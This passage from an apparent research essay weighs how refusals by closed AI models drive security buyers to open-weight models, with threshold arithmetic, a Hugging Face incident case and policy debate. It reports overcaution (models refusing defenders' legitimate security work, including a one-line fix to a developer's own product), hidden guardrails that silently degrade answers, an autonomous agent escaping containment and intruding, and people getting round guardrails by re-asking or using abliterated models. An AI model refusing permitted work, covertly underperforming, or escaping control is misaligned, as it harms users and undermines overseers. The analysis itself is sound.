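
which means that r is above 25 percent. At exactly 25 percent, the closed model accepts 75 of her 100 tasks and succeeds at 60 of them, as many as the open model would.

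A buyer who can use both models sends every task to the closed model first, then sends the open model only the tasks the closed one refuses. The table shows how many of 100 tasks succeed.

| Tasks the closed model refuses | Closed model only | Open model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 60 | 79 |
| 25 | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| 40 | 48 | 60 | 72 |

If a buyer has 100 tasks and the closed model refuses 40 of them, a buyer who can use only one model will move all 100 to the open model. A buyer who can use both will move only the 40 refused tasks, so the closed model's vendor forgoes the income from those but keeps the other 60.

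An open model can help a closed vendor keep buyers who would otherwise switch to a closed rival. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the vendor's model completes 76 and refuses 5, while a rival's model completes 78 and refuses none. A buyer limited to one model would choose the rival. If she can send the five refused tasks to an open model, and it completes three of them, she gets 79 done and stays with the vendor. Similarly, the ability to remove refusals from an open model limits the competitive penalty its developer faces for them.

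So the fourth premise is wrong, because the two markets aren't separate. Open models can take work that closed vendors refuse, but they can also make refusals less important in competition among those vendors.

The 25 percent threshold depends heavily on the gap between the two models' success rates. If the open model succeeded at 76 percent of tasks, the buyer limited to one model would switch once refusals passed 5 percent. The threshold also falls if the open model is cheaper. AISI estimated that tasks both models solved every time cost about $15 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6 with GLM-5.2. Suppose the tasks in the example have these costs, and each success is worth $100 to the buyer. An accepted task then earns her $80 − $15 = $65 on average with the closed model and $60 − $6 = $54 with the open one, so she switches once refusals pass 17 percent. If each success is worth only $50, she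 earns $25 and $24, and switches once refusals pass 4 percent.

Using both models adds costs, such as approving a second supplier. The firm that lost 20 requests a month to refusals, each worth $5, would recover about $60 a month with an open model that succeeds at 60 percent, which would hardly cover that approval. The security company with dozens of refusals a day would recover the expense quickly. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to record how often models refuse them, which is the number they would need for this decision.

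Splitting the work also requires the buyer to notice the refusals. Hacktron, which sells AI tools for finding security flaws, tests open models because it considers dependence on frontier models risky. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that they can plan around a model that openly blocks security work. They worry more about hidden guardrails, which make a model worse at a task without any notice to the user. If a model returns a poor answer instead of a refusal, the buyer doesn't know to send that task to another model and can only compare the models' overall results.

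Hacktron had eight models search the code of a small web application for 15 known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got a weighted score of 89 percent, compared with 69 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 and 60 for GLM-5.2. If those scores held for all of Hacktron's work, GPT-5.5 would have to refuse about 22 percent of it before DeepSeek V4 became the better single choice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 46 percent, so it was already a worse choice than DeepSeek V4 on this application. Pedhapati and his colleagues aren't sure why it scored so low, but they suspect that guardrails interfered or that the model dismissed correct findings while reasoning. Because the test was so small, the ranking could easily change on another one.

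### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped its containment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models the staff tried as Claude Opus and Fable.

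The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The log also contained stolen credentials, which never left the company's systems.

This is the clearest case of a buyer turning to an open model because of a refusal. Hugging Face might have chosen GLM-5.2 for privacy alone, but it tried the closed models first, so the refusals probably caused the switch. In its account, it moved only the work that the closed models had blocked, like the buyer with two models in the example.

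Hugging Face also names the official release of GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention removing any refusals, which fits SaferAI's finding that the model refused none of its hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

Hugging Face is an unusual buyer because its business is distributing open models and it already had the hardware. A smaller firm could use GLM-5.2 through a hosting company, but that would send its stolen credentials outside its systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also told the providers about the problem.

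OpenAI responded within days. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters story, quotes a 21 July post in which OpenAI said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. A vendor that fears losing customers to open models would do the same, but OpenAI had a more pressing reason, because its own technology had caused the intrusion. A small company whose refused work had nothing to do with OpenAI could not expect such quick attention.

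David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew the conclusion that Hugging Face had avoided. He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he wrote (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that closed models refused to work on. This is one developer's claim, and SiliconANGLE notes that it is not a benchmark result.

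### What security researchers say

In July 2026 several security researchers told TechCrunch about their experience with guardrails, according to a summary by the French technology site Begeek. Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, complained that answers were inconsistent and limits changed almost daily, even within the vendors' programmes for verified customers. He said this drives serious researchers towards models they can download and run themselves, such as GLM. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker said that Anthropic's tools, when used outside its programme, became almost useless as soon as they detected security work.

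Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained that defenders run into refusals so often because a request for an exploit can come from an attacker or a defender. A defender may have to exploit a flaw to find out whether it is real and worth fixing.

Refusals are only one reason these researchers give for using open models. Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of CrowdFense, finds the verification programmes infantilising, but his team uses frontier models for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). He prefers models that run locally for finding flaws and writing exploits, because a valuable flaw could otherwise leak or end up in a vendor's training data. He might well keep that work on local models even if closed models stopped refusing it.

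Many refused buyers probably complain and stay. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found an oversight that one line would fix, but its safeguards stopped it from making the change. He objects that getting an exemption means waiting several working days and handing over an identity document, and that the request might still be rejected. He points out that criminals can use abliterated models without asking anyone, but he doesn't say he has moved to one.

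Not all criminals turn to open models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers whose logs Cisco's researchers recovered had mostly used closed models and easily got round the guardrails. Many of those logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex and similar tools, so the sample may leave out hackers who use only open models.

These accounts show that some refused buyers do use open models. They can't show how many, because journalists look for people with complaints, which leaves out customers who were never refused.

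### What vendors' revenue can tell us

Closed vendors that refuse some requests have still grown very large, and refusals have clearly not driven most of Anthropic's customers away. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (the yearly income implied by its current sales) above $65 billion. They also judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had produced this revenue.

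But we can't tell from a vendor's revenue how much its refusals cost. Suppose its revenue rises from $30 billion to $65 billion in a year, and would have reached $68 billion if its models had refused nothing. The refusals cost it $3 billion, but an outsider sees only the $35 billion of growth. Better models, new products and a growing market can easily hide a loss of that size.

The figures are even less informative about buyers who use both kinds of model, because refused work can move from a closed model to an open one without affecting either developer's income. Anthropic earned little or nothing from the log analysis that its safeguards blocked, so its income did not fall when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai may have earned nothing either, because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines.

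The growth of open models is just as hard to interpret. CNA reports that GLM-5.2 climbed quickly in OpenRouter's usage charts and that Zhipu's shares had risen almost ninefold since January. Some of its new users may have come because American models refused them. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 while costing about half as much to run, so buyers might switch to it even if no model had ever refused them.

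A better test would compare customers' spending before and after a vendor tightened its safeguards, as Anthropic did in April 2026. The vendor could compare customers in computer security, whose requests were blocked more often after the change, with customers in a field such as accounting, whose requests were hardly ever blocked. If both groups' spending had grown at the same rate before the change, and security customers' spending grew more slowly afterwards, refusals would be the most likely cause. Only the vendors have the records needed for this comparison.

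### Whether the open alternative will last

Buyers can turn to open models only while developers keep releasing good ones and governments allow it. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes their argument that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. The companies also acknowledged that open models carry "real and distinct risks."

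Anthropic did not sign. A few days later, Amodei disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He could hold this view about safety research without wanting a ban. Sacks had already accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Eliminating those competitors would certainly benefit the closed developers, because refused buyers would have fewer alternatives.

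A ban on new releases would make open models a worse alternative only gradually, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose the open model in the example stayed at 60 percent while the closed one improved from 80 to 90 percent. The buyer limited to one model would then stay with the closed one until it refused a third of her tasks, rather than a quarter. A buyer with both could still send the refused tasks to the old open model and get 60 percent of them done. Buyers who depend on a host would suffer sooner if the ban also covered hosting.

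Export controls can also cut off buyers' access to closed models. According to Begeek, the United States restricted exports of Claude Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, but Mythos 5 became available again only to approved American organisations. Pedhapati and his colleagues cite export controls as one reason for testing open models. A buyer may therefore want an open model in reserve even if a closed one has never refused her.

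Governments are more likely to restrict open weights if attackers use them to do visible damage. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and more than a month after its weights were released, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

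Developers then disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and the programming platform GitLab, and people began to speak of "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He expected a costly and difficult change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He also thought he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not disaster.

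Some of the new evidence came from a test of GLM-5.3 that Epoch published on 29 October. Firefox users do not receive a security fix as soon as it is published. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. One of the attacks let a website take files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Lambert answers that an attacker would still have to set up the website and bring people to it, so finding the exploit is only one step towards doing harm.

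A rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence about open models. Each disclosure may mean that a defender found a flaw before an attacker did, and we can't tell from the number of disclosures which models people used to find the flaws. Lambert's original argument also depends on GLM-5.3 being as good as Mythos, which is doubtful given Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber capabilities. That gap would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with frontier models from January or February, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April. If GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos, its quiet first month is weak evidence of what an open Mythos would have done.
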